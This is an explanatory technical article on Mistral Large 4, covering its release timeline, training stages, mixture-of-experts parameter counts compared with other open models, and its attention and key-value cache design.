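# Mistral Large 4: architecture and training on Nvidia chips in Europe

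## What Mistral Large 4 is and how such models are built

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. It was developed by Mistral AI, a Paris company whose co-founders include Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, and Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports from an interview with Lample that the model accepts images as well as text but produces only text, including computer code. Mistral says the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 49 billion of them on any one piece of text. The company nicknamed it "Le Chonk", internet slang for a very fat cat, after fans spent June joking about an imaginary giant model named "Le Chaton Fat".

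On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, which let developers send requests to the model on Mistral's servers but not download it. The company promised to release the weights, the files containing all the model's parameters, at the end of the month. Both Franzen and Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, gave the date that day as 27 October. Mistral posted the files on 29 October on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) covered the release the same day, and *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026) introduced the model on Hugging Face's blog.

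Mistral used the three weeks in between for outside testing and more training. It gave cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities a version of the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities so that they could red-team it, or attack it to find where it fails or does harm. Testing before release makes sense for a downloadable model because the company cannot recall copies that people already have, whereas it can correct a model on its own servers at any time. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a newsletter overview from November, the less restricted version stayed with the vetted partners and is not part of the open release.

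Mistral launched the preview partway through reinforcement learning, a late training stage in which the model practises tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to how each attempt scores. The training that followed changed the model. By 29 October Mistral was reporting 41% on a test of coding work in a terminal, up from 28% for the preview. Stanciuc reports that early testers also asked for more control over how much the model reasons before it answers, and the released model has low, medium and high settings for this. Scores and complaints from mid-October therefore apply to an earlier set of parameters than the one people can now download.

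### From text to a predicted token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. A small program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into these tokens. A typical tokeniser would cut the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" into five tokens, one per word, while a rare name or a long German compound might need several. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 entries.

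The network first looks up each token in its embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the vocabulary. In a model of this size, each vector is several thousand numbers long. The five tokens in the example become a sequence of five vectors. At this point, the vector for "cabinet" is the same as it would be in any other sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer layer, which consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block.

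Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. For each position, the network computes how relevant each earlier position is, turns these relevances into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those positions into the current vector. In the example, the next word is probably a verb, which has to be plural because its subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In a well-trained model, attention in one or more of the layers puts enough weight on "keys" for the last position, that of "cabinet", to receive the information that the subject is plural.

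The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of numbers, sets some of the results to zero or close to it, and multiplies by another table to return to the original length. Most of a large model's parameters sit in these blocks. Large 4 uses a mixture of experts, which replaces the single block with many smaller ones and runs only a few of them for each token. This lets the model store 1.05 trillion parameters and use 49 billion at a time.

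After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "are", "were" and "is", with scores of 5, 4 and 3. The powers are about 148.4, 54.6 and 20.1, which add up to 223.1, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The program picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the network runs again to predict the next token. A page of output takes many hundreds of these rounds.

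A parameter is one of the numbers in the tables that do this work. A table that turns a vector of 5,000 numbers into another vector of 5,000 numbers holds 25 million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. A model's total is the sum over all its tables.

### How training sets the parameters

Before training, a model's parameters are random, so its predictions are effectively random too. Mistral's phrase "trained from scratch" means that the company started with random parameters rather than another model's trained ones.

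Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The model receives a very large body of text and, at every position, predicts the next token. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example, the error would be −ln 0.665, or about 0.41, if the text continued with "are", and −ln 0.09, or about 2.41, if it continued with "is". An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter in use would have reduced the error, and the training program moves each one a little in that direction. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way. Because text contains arithmetic, legal argument, working programs and many facts, a model that has learned none of these will predict it badly.

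What comes out of pre-training is good at continuing text and rather unreliable at doing what a user asks. Developers therefore add further stages, and the list can be long. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a much smaller mixture of experts, with 16 billion total parameters, and they name six stages:

1. pre-training;
2. mid-training, which in most projects is a shorter run on more carefully selected text;
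3. long-context extension, which gets the model used to long documents;
4. supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers;
5. direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers of which one is better;
6. reinforcement learning.

It is unclear how closely Mistral followed this order with Large 4, but it did use pre-training and then a substantial stretch of reinforcement learning.

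In reinforcement learning, the model gets a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, with no text to copy. It makes a complete attempt, or rollout, which may run to many thousands of tokens. The attempt then gets a score, which for a bug can come from an automatic check that the repaired program passes its tests. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less so. The method can improve a model beyond the examples it has seen, but only on tasks for which somebody can build a reliable score. Mistral could improve Large 4 within three weeks of the preview because it continued this last stage without repeating the expensive first one.

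When training ends, the model is a set of very large files of numbers and a short description of how to arrange them into layers. A developer can keep those files and sell access to the model through its servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their main models. If it publishes them instead, the model has open weights. As Dotson points out, a company that downloads the files can run the model on its own hardware, inside its own firewall, and keep sensitive data away from outside parties. It can also train the model further. Open weights do not by themselves include the training data or the programs that ran the training, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. The licence determines what they may lawfully do with it, and Large 4's licence restricts companies that offer the model as a service.

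### Large 4 among Mistral's models

Mistral had already used a mixture of experts in its early Mixtral series, and it returned to the design at the end of 2025 with Large 3, the direct predecessor of Large 4 (Mistral, 2025). Small 4 followed in March 2026. Mistral (2026) presented it as the company's first model to combine step-by-step reasoning, image input and coding agents. Until then, the company had kept these in separate model families, Magistral, Pixtral and Devstral.

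| Model | Announced | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window | GPUs used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 256,000 tokens | 3,000 Nvidia H200 |
| Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 256,000 tokens | not stated |
| Large 4 | 6 October 2026 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million tokens | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell |

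The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. GPUs are the chips that do the model's arithmetic.

Between Large 3 and Large 4, the total number of parameters grew by about 56% and the number of active parameters by about 20%, so the work per token grew much less than the size of the model. The number of GPUs rose by 27%, but this is a poor measure of the difference in training computation, because a Grace Blackwell GPU is newer and faster than an H200 and the length of a training run matters as much as the number of chips.

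The number of active parameters depends on which layers are counted. Small 4 has 6 billion, or 8 billion including the embedding layer and the output layer that computes the final scores. Large 4 has 49 billion without those layers and 52 billion with them, as Maier explains. Reports on the preview gave 49 billion and reports from the day of the weights release gave 52 billion because the later figure includes these layers, not because the model changed. For Large 3, Mistral gave only the figure of 41 billion without saying which layers it covers, so the 20% growth from Large 3 to Large 4 is approximate.

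Large 4 is now Mistral's flagship model. In its documentation for Large 3, Mistral (2025) lists that model's deprecation date as 31 October 2026 and tells developers to use Large 4 for new work. The company also plans to build a new generation of specialised models on Large 4.

### What Mistral has disclosed

Most of what the public knows about Large 4 comes from Mistral itself. Its two announcements, of 6 and 29 October, are partly technical and largely sales material. Its developer documentation has more exact figures. It lists 1.05 trillion total parameters, rounded to one trillion in the announcements, plus a component of 1.6 billion parameters that processes images.

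The released files are better evidence than either on the model's design. Anyone who downloads them can count the parameters, layers and experts, so a false statement about the architecture would soon be noticed. Other developers already work with the files. Unsloth, which repackages models for use with other software, offers a converted version, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, with the larger active count in its name. But the files contain very little information about how the model was trained, and nobody can tell from them how many chips Mistral used, for how long, or on what text.

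The public depends on Mistral for the model's history, and the accounts differ slightly. Mistral gave the number of GPUs as 3,800, while Franzen reported 4,000 and Stanciuc about 4,000, both on the day of the announcement. The press figure is most likely rounded from Mistral's. Both reporters add that training took about two months. Interviews and briefings are useful for such details, but they are still Mistral's account relayed by reporters, so two articles that repeat the same briefing do not confirm each other.

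Outside tests provide more independent evidence, but they measure what the model can do and show only indirectly how Mistral built it. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has run its own tests on the released model. Other results come from Mistral or from comparisons it took part in, such as a blind rating of coding answers with the firm Surge AI, and Maier is right to separate these from the independent results.

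As of early December 2026, Mistral does not appear to have published a technical report on Large 4. Such a report sets out a model's architecture, data and training method, as Liu and colleagues did for their model. At the preview, Mistral promised to share further details of the architecture and its post-training methods, meaning everything after pre-training, in the weeks before it released the weights. Much of the architecture is now known from the released files.

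## Total and active parameters in the mixture of experts

Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters on each token, or 4.7% of its total. The share is small because a router in the feed-forward part of each layer selects only a few of the small blocks, called experts, for each token. Attention works as it does in an ordinary, or dense, model, and every token uses all of the attention parameters.

### One token, one layer

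Call the vector that enters the layer x. The router holds a vector wᵢ of the same length for each expert i. It multiplies x and wᵢ number by number and adds up the products, which gives the expert's score:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x

The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. It then turns the k remaining scores into weights that add up to one, with the same exponential formula that the last layer uses for probabilities:

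gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the k selected experts)

Each selected expert Eᵢ processes x. Many models also have a shared expert S, which every token passes through whatever the router picks. The output of the layer is the weighted sum of the selected experts plus the shared one:

y = S(x) + (sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k selected experts)

The network adds y to x and passes the result on to the next layer.

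For example, suppose a toy layer has four routed experts, k = 2, and vectors of two numbers, where x is (1, 2) and the shared expert returns (0.5, 0.5).

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.269 | (−1, 4) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1.0 | none | does not run |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.731 | (2, 0) |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | none | does not run |

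Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores. The exponentials of their scores are 12.18 and 4.48, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The first number of the output is 0.5 + 0.269 × (−1) + 0.731 × 2 = 1.69, and the second is 0.5 + 0.269 × 4 + 0.731 × 0 = 1.58. Experts 2 and 4 take up memory but require no computation for this token. A token with the vector (2, −1) would go to experts 2 and 1.

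Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. The router of Marin, an open model that finished pre-training in November, passes each score separately through a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + exp(−s)) (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). In the toy layer, this would turn the two winning scores into 0.924 and 0.818 and the weights into 0.53 and 0.47, so the two experts would contribute almost equally. Marin also scales its weights to add up to 2.5 instead of 1, which gives the routed experts more influence relative to the two shared ones.

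The router in every layer chooses experts separately for each token, so the words of a single sentence may go through hundreds of different experts. The word "expert" is misleading, because nobody assigns the experts a subject such as law or chemistry.

### Four of 128 experts

Maier reports that Large 4 sends each token through 4 of 128 routed experts plus a shared one. Mistral calls the design "granular" in its documentation but doesn't give the number of experts there. Maier used AI to help write the newsletter, so the figure should be checked. It is consistent with Mistral AI's model card for Small 4, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, which also lists 128 experts with 4 active.

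The published totals provide a second check. Apart from small differences in counting, the parameters a token does not use are those of the 124 experts it skips out of 128. Counting the embedding and output layers in both totals, the unused part is 1,050 − 52 = 998 billion parameters, or about 8 billion per expert across all layers. The four experts a token uses therefore have about 32 billion. That leaves nearly 17 billion of the 49 billion active parameters for the parts every token uses, mainly attention and the shared expert, which is a reasonable size.

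The totals are consistent with 4 active experts out of 128, but they aren't proof. A model with 8 active experts out of 256, each half as large, would have the same totals. The configuration file released with the weights records the number of experts directly, so it is a more reliable source than the newsletter or the arithmetic.

The same split explains why 4.7% of the parameters are active when the router picks only 3.1% of the experts. The selected experts make up 3.1% of the model, and the parts that every token uses add another 1.6%.

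"Granular" means that the experts are many and narrow. For example, a layer might have eight experts and run two of them for each token. If each expert is split into four narrower ones and eight of the resulting 32 run, the layer stores as many parameters as before and does as much work per token, but the router can choose among about 10.5 million combinations instead of 28. When only a quarter of what a wide expert has learned is useful for a token, the layer no longer has to run the other three quarters as well. The drawbacks are more routing and smaller multiplications, which GPUs handle less efficiently.

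Choosing 4 of 128 experts allows about 10.7 million combinations per layer. This division is far finer than in Mistral's first Mixtral, which ran two of eight experts, but rather coarse by 2026 standards. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) follows the growth of open models from a handful of experts per layer to nearly 900.

### 49 or 52 billion

Only one of the two published counts of active parameters includes the embedding and output layers, which together hold about 3 billion parameters. Each layer has a table with one row per vocabulary entry.

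Leaving out the embedding layer makes sense when estimating computation, because the network only looks up one row of that table for each token and multiplies nothing. Predicting a token, however, requires a multiplication with every row of the output layer. If the two tables are equally large, the model therefore uses about 50.5 billion parameters in arithmetic when it writes a token, which is between the two published figures. The difference of 3% either way is too small to matter for most purposes, but it does matter when someone compares two models using a different counting convention for each.

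The usual figures for Large 3, 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, include the image encoder. Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, lists a language model of 673 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, and an image encoder of 2.5 billion. Mistral lists the image encoder separately for Large 4, so the language model's active parameters grew from 39 to 49 billion, or 26%, rather than the 20% that the headline figures suggest. If the 39 billion includes the embedding and output layers, the comparable figure for Large 4 is 52 billion and the growth is 33%.

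### Counting from the dimensions

An expert in a current model has three matrices of parameters, one more than a simple feed-forward block. Two of them each turn the incoming vector of length d into a vector of length m, the width of the expert. Each number in one of these vectors then multiplies the corresponding number in the other, so values near zero in the first suppress values in the second. The third matrix turns the result back into a vector of length d. One expert in one layer therefore has 3 × d × m parameters.

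Small 4 is a good test of the method because its dimensions are easy to find. NVIDIA documents default settings for an architecture called "mistral4", with d = 4,096, m = 2,048, 36 layers, 128 routed experts and one shared expert. These settings add up to 119 billion parameters, the published size of Small 4, although the name and the limit of 1,048,576 token positions might suggest Large 4. One expert with these widths has 25.2 million parameters, so 128 of them in each of the 36 layers have 116 billion. The shared experts add 0.9 billion, attention about 1 billion and the two vocabulary tables 1.1 billion.

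The active count matches the published figures less closely. The five active experts in each of the 36 layers have 4.5 billion parameters in all. Attention brings this to about 5.6 billion, and the vocabulary tables bring it to 6.6 billion. That is close to the 6.5 billion on Small 4's model card but well below the 8 billion Mistral has also published. Active counts seem to be less precise than totals, even when they come from the developer.

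ApX, a site that collects model specifications, lists a vector length of 7,168 and 61 layers for Large 3. The parameters per expert can be estimated by assuming that each expert is 4,096 wide, that 58 of the 61 layers have experts, and that the router picks 4 of 128. One expert then has 3 × 7,168 × 4,096 parameters, or 88.1 million, in each layer and 5.11 billion over 58 layers. The model card lists 673 billion total parameters and 39 billion active ones, so a token skips 634 billion. Dividing that by the 124 experts the router doesn't pick also gives 5.11 billion, which is close enough to accept the assumptions.

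Large 3's routed experts total 654 billion parameters, 97% of the language model. If each shared expert is the same size as a routed one, the shared experts take up 5 billion of the remaining 19 billion. Attention accounts for most of the rest.

The totals for Large 4 give the size of an expert but not its dimensions. Each expert has about 8 billion parameters over all layers, so the product of vector length, expert width and number of layers has to be about 2.7 billion. Reaching that size would take about 91 layers with experts, instead of Large 3's 58, if the vector length and expert width stayed the same, or a 57% increase in the product of those two dimensions if the number of layers did.

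The vocabulary tables weakly suggest that Large 4 is a wider network than Large 3, unless Mistral enlarged the vocabulary. If Large 4 uses the vocabulary of 131,072 tokens in NVIDIA's settings, two tables totaling 3 billion parameters imply vectors of about 11,400 numbers. The 3 billion is the difference between two rounded figures, 49 and 52 billion, so the vectors could have anywhere from about 7,600 to 15,300 numbers, but even the low end is above Large 3's 7,168. The configuration file has the actual dimensions.

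Where the added parameters went is clearer, provided that both models use 4 of 128 experts:

| Billions of parameters | Large 3 | Large 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routed experts | 654 | 1,030 | +376 |
| Everything else | 19 | 20 | +1 |
| Whole language model | 673 | 1,050 | +377 |
| Routed experts used per token | 20 | 32 | +12 |

Almost all the growth is in the routed experts. On this reading, Mistral kept the same number of experts and made each one 57% larger, while attention, the shared expert and the vocabulary tables stayed about the same size in total.

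### Keeping the experts busy

Nothing in the routing formula spreads tokens evenly. Early in training, some experts happen to be slightly more useful than others, so the router learns to send them more tokens, and training on those tokens makes them more useful still. Without a correction, a few experts can end up processing most of the tokens while the others stay close to their random starting values, which wastes most of the model's parameters.

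One remedy for uneven use of the experts is to add a penalty for it to the training error. This works, but it pulls the parameters away from the values that predict best. Another is to add an adjustable offset to each expert's score when the router selects experts, lower for busy experts and higher for idle ones. Marin uses a method of this kind that Dial calls quantile balancing. Roughly, it uses the distribution of each expert's scores over many tokens to shift the cut-off so that every expert is selected for about an equal share of tokens. With 8 of 384 experts selected per token, that share is one token in 48.

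An even load also matters for speed. Developers usually place different experts on different GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. Suppose 1,000 tokens reach a layer that sends each token to 4 of its 128 experts. That makes 4,000 assignments, or about 31 per expert on average. If one expert gets 100, its GPU takes about three times as long as the average, and the other GPUs have to wait for it.

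Marin's developers at first capped the number of tokens each expert could accept. The program dropped assignments above the cap, so a token could pass through a layer with only seven of its eight experts. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts the dropped share at 3.4% of all assignments. Later in the run, the team switched to a method in which GPUs exchange batches of unequal size.

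The exchange takes time because a GPU has to send each token's vector to wherever the selected experts are and get the results back. With the dimensions of Large 3 and two bytes per number, a vector is 14 kilobytes. Sending it to four experts and back moves 115 kilobytes per layer, or up to 6.7 megabytes per token over 58 layers, and training needs further traffic to compute the corrections. Marin reduces this traffic by compressing each vector to half its length before the experts process it.

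NVIDIA's default settings for Mistral's architecture contain another remedy. They divide the 128 experts into eight groups of 16 and choose all four experts for a token from one group. If a group sits on one GPU or server, the token's vector only has to go to one place. Such defaults are sometimes placeholders, though, and it is unclear whether Mistral trained Small 4 or Large 4 that way.

### Is a sparse model worth it?

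Sparse models use only a small share of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. The usual argument for them is that the computation per token depends on the active parameters, while the amount a model can learn depends on the total. A sparse model should therefore learn more than a dense one for the same amount of computation.

The computation needed per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations per token. A dense model with 1,050 billion parameters would need 2,100 billion, about 21 times as many. In both kinds of model, attention adds some work that grows with the length of the text.

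A sparse model's advantage can be smaller in training time than in operations. Marin's run reached 21.5% utilisation, so its GPUs did about a fifth of the arithmetic they are capable of. Wojdyla names communication, padding (blank entries that bring batches to a fixed size) and the efficiency of the low-level programs as factors that reduce the benefit of sparsity in practice. If a dense model reached 40% on the same hardware, a sparse model's advantage of 21 to one in operations would shrink to about 11 or 12 to one in time, which is still very large.

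Sparsity does not reduce the memory a model needs. Wojdyla counts 16 bytes per parameter during training with a common set-up: the parameter in two levels of precision, the correction computed for it, and the running averages that the training program keeps. On that basis, Large 4 would need 16.8 trillion bytes, the full capacity of 85 Nvidia B200 GPUs, before it processed any text. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would fit on four. When many people use the model, the idle experts cannot be kept in slower storage either, because different tokens are routed to different experts. If the router distributes tokens evenly, a batch of just 100 tokens will use about 96% of the experts in a layer.

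It is harder to test the claim that a model can learn more if it has more total parameters but the same number of active ones. A clean test would be to train several models on the same data, with the same number of active parameters, and vary only the number of experts. The figures from Marin and from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, fall short of this in different ways.

Expert parallelism allowed Marin's developers to train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, with about 23 billion active either way. This comparison concerns what their hardware could train, not how well the two models would have performed. They had validated their approach to balancing in an earlier, smaller run on 326 billion tokens, with 32 billion total and 5 billion active parameters.

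According to the blog post *Kimi K3 GGUF*, Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 improved about 2.5 times as much per unit of training computation as Kimi K2. K3 is sparser than K2, but it also has a new form of attention and better training recipes. The figure covers all these changes, so sparsity may account for much or little of the gain.

Adding total parameters without adding active ones probably helps more with recalling facts than with reasoning. An expert that runs on one token in 32 can store facts that are rarely needed. Working through a long proof or debugging a program also takes computation at each step, and idle experts supply none.

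Each expert is also trained on less data as the number of experts grows. Marin was trained on 18 trillion tokens, but because it used 8 of its 384 experts for each token, the average routed expert processed 375 billion. In Large 4, the average routed expert processes about 3% of the tokens. Adding experts without adding text leaves each one less well trained, and at some point an additional expert will have too little data to learn from.

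Whether a sparse model gives more per operation depends on which dense model it replaces. Large 4 can process about 21 times as much text as a dense model of the same total size for the same number of operations, and the dense model seems unlikely to make up for that within any realistic budget. Compared with a dense model of 49 billion parameters, Large 4 does the same amount of computation per token but has far more capacity to store what it learns, so it should be better if there is enough training text. In exchange, it needs more memory and engineering. This trade-off suits a company with thousands of GPUs. It is much worse for someone with a single server and few users, who has to hold all 1,050 billion parameters in memory even though each token uses only 49 billion.

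### Large 4 beside other open models

Large 4 is moderately sparse by 2026 standards. The closest model in size is the Chinese company Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. vLLM's guide to running it, *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, lists 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and 8 of 384 routed experts active per token. The table adds the developers' published counts for two influential Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and GLM-4.5 (July 2025). The last column divides the parameters that a token skips by the number of experts it skips.

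| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share | Routed experts per token | One expert over all layers (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 32 | 9.0% | 8 of 160 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 673 | 39 | 5.8% | 4 of 128 (inferred) | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6.5 | 5.5% | 4 of 128 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 49 | 4.7% | 4 of 128 | 8.0 |
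| Marin | 535 | 23 | 4.3% | 8 of 384 | 1.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,020 | 42 | 4.1% | 8 of 384 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 3.1 |

The four largest models since Large 3 have shares of active parameters that are closer together than their expert counts suggest. Kimi K3 runs 1.8% of its routed experts for each token, compared with 3.1% in Large 4, yet its active share is only one percentage point lower. By the same calculation as for Large 4, Kimi K3's 16 selected experts have about 49 billion parameters, and the other 55 billion active parameters are in parts that every token uses.

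Large 4 has unusually large experts, about three times the size of those in MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model with nearly the same total parameter count. Xiaomi and Moonshot use many small experts, while Mistral seems to have kept 128 and enlarged them. Using fewer, larger experts suits the hardware because there are fewer places to send each token and the multiplications are bigger, but it also gives the router less choice. The scores of finished models cannot show which effect is stronger at a trillion parameters, since the models also differ in their data and later training.

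The flagship models of DeepSeek and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, have more than doubled in size. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 at 744 billion. Tencent's Hy4-preview, also in the gallery, has the same 49 billion active parameters as Large 4 but 770 billion in total, so it does roughly the same work per token with 27% fewer parameters to keep in memory.

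## Attention, long context, image input and memory

A server that runs Large 4 needs memory for the parameters and for the text it is processing. The memory for the text grows with every token and depends on the design of the attention blocks. Mistral has said much less about that design than about the experts.

### Why long text is expensive

In an attention block, the network multiplies the vector at every position by three tables of parameters, which gives three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query at position i and the key at position j determine how relevant j is to i:

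score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps long keys from producing very large scores. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose that at the end of "The keys to the cabinet" the scores are 4 for "keys", 2 for "cabinet" itself and 0 for the other three tokens. The weights are then 0.84 for "keys", 0.11 for "cabinet" and 0.015 for each of the rest. Most of the output comes from the value vector of "keys".

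Each block runs this computation many times in parallel with different tables, and each run is called a head. ApX lists 128 heads per layer for Large 3, with 128 numbers per head.

Each token attends to itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 pairs to score in every head of every layer. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for a thousand tokens to 500 billion for a million.

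With Large 3's dimensions, attending to one earlier token takes about 5 million operations across all heads and layers. The active parameters require 98 billion operations for each token. If Large 4 is similar, attention would exceed that once the text passes about 20,000 tokens. At the millionth token, attention would take 5 trillion operations, about 50 times as many as everything else.

The scores used to be a memory problem too. Storing the full table of scores for a million tokens, with 64 heads and two bytes per score, takes 128 terabytes for a single layer. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) puts the requirement before 2022 at more than 130 terabytes. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, avoids storing the full table by computing the scores in small blocks and discarding each block after use, but it doesn't remove the arithmetic.

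### The key-value cache

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while a model generates text, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The server therefore stores them in a key-value cache. For each new token, it computes one query, one key and one value per head, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

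The size of the cache is a simple product:

cache = tokens × layers × numbers stored per token and layer × bytes per number

Ordinary multi-head attention stores a key and a value for every head. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and each value, that is 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Over Large 3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a token would take 4 megabytes and a million tokens would take 4 terabytes, several times as much as the weights.

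One way to shrink the cache is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *DeepSeek MLA* (Owen, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with eight sets of keys and values in each of its 80 layers. The model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. Large 3 uses a different method that makes the cache even smaller.

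### Multi-head latent attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024 with its model DeepSeek-V2. Instead of storing keys and values, the server stores a short vector from which it can compute them. With Large 3's dimensions, the method works as follows:

1. The network multiplies the incoming vector x, which has 7,168 numbers, by a table D. The result is the latent vector c = Dx, which has only 512 numbers.
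2. From the same x, it computes a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position. All heads share this key.
3. The server stores these 576 numbers and nothing else.
4. Each head h has two tables, Uₕ and Wₕ, that turn the latent vector into its own key, Uₕc, and its own value, Wₕc.

The server can rearrange the calculation to avoid rebuilding the keys of a million tokens for every new token, which would be very slow. The score depends on the product q · (Uₕc), which equals (Uₕᵀq) · c, where ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns. The server can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with all the stored latent vectors. It can handle the values similarly, by adding up the weighted latent vectors before multiplying by Wₕ.

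Step 2 is necessary because these models represent position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. If they rotated the rebuilt keys, a different rotation would come between q and Uₕ for every token, and the rearrangement would no longer work. The separate positional key keeps the rotation out of the latent part.

The method's drawback is that all 128 heads must get their keys and values from the same 512 numbers. Training adjusts D together with everything else, so the network learns which information to keep. According to Owen, DeepSeek reported a cache 93.3% smaller than that of its earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

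| Attention design, with 61 layers and 2 bytes per number | Numbers per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 4.0 TB |
| Grouped-query, 8 sets of keys and values | 2,048 | 250 KB | 250 GB |
| Multi-head latent | 576 | 70 KB | 70 GB |

The 70,272 bytes per token in the last row is Owen's figure for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same attention dimensions that ApX reports for Large 3. ApX labels the design "Multi-Layer Attention", but the 512-number latent and 69 kilobytes per token it lists only fit latent attention. ApX's hardware calculator is less reliable. For a text of 8,000 tokens, it adds 30.5 gigabytes of cache, which is the amount for uncompressed keys and values, while latent attention needs about 0.6 gigabytes.

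### What Large 4 uses

Large 4 most likely keeps latent attention, perhaps in modified form. This can be checked in the model's configuration file. Mistral's documentation does not describe the attention design, and the other evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence about Large 4's attention comes from Small 4, Mistral's last new model before it. NVIDIA's code for the "mistral4" architecture replaces the standard latent attention component with one named Mistral4MLA, so Mistral had kept latent attention in Small 4 and changed some detail of it. This code is older than Large 4, though.

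The recommended settings for running Large 4 are a second clue. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) describes an example from Hugging Face's guide that spreads the model over eight GPUs and turns on decode-context parallelism. This option splits the cache by position, so each GPU holds the stored results for part of the text. It mainly helps when a model has fewer sets of keys and values than the server has GPUs. In latent attention, all heads share a single set, so without the option every GPU would need a full copy. If Large 4 had eight sets, like Llama 3.1 70B, each GPU could store one set.

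Mistral also had reasons to replace latent attention. It shrinks the cache but doesn't reduce the number of attention scores, so the time needed to read a long prompt still grows with the square of its length. Newer designs reduce both. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, combines compressed attention with caches shared between layers. By three.dev's count, it needs only 890 megabytes of cache for a million tokens. If Mistral had made a change of that size, it would probably have advertised it.

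If Large 4 still stores 576 numbers per layer for each token, the only unknown in its cache size is the number of layers. Wider vectors or experts do not change the cache size. If Mistral added parameters by widening the network and kept 61 layers, the cache still takes 70 kilobytes per token. If it kept the widths and added layers instead, Large 4 would have about 94 layers and need 108 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would take between 70 and 108 gigabytes, or half that if the server stores each number in one byte.

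### A million tokens

Mistral gives the context window as one million tokens, and Unsloth lists the released model's exact maximum as 1,048,576 (2^20). Other listings from the preview period gave half that. ModelIndex.ai's *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), updated on 7 October, showed a window of 524,288 tokens and a maximum output of 262,144. Le Fil IA's *Mistral lance une préversion de son LLM frontière Mistral Large 4* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news article, reports that Artificial Analysis also listed 524,000 and suggests that the number came from an earlier preview.

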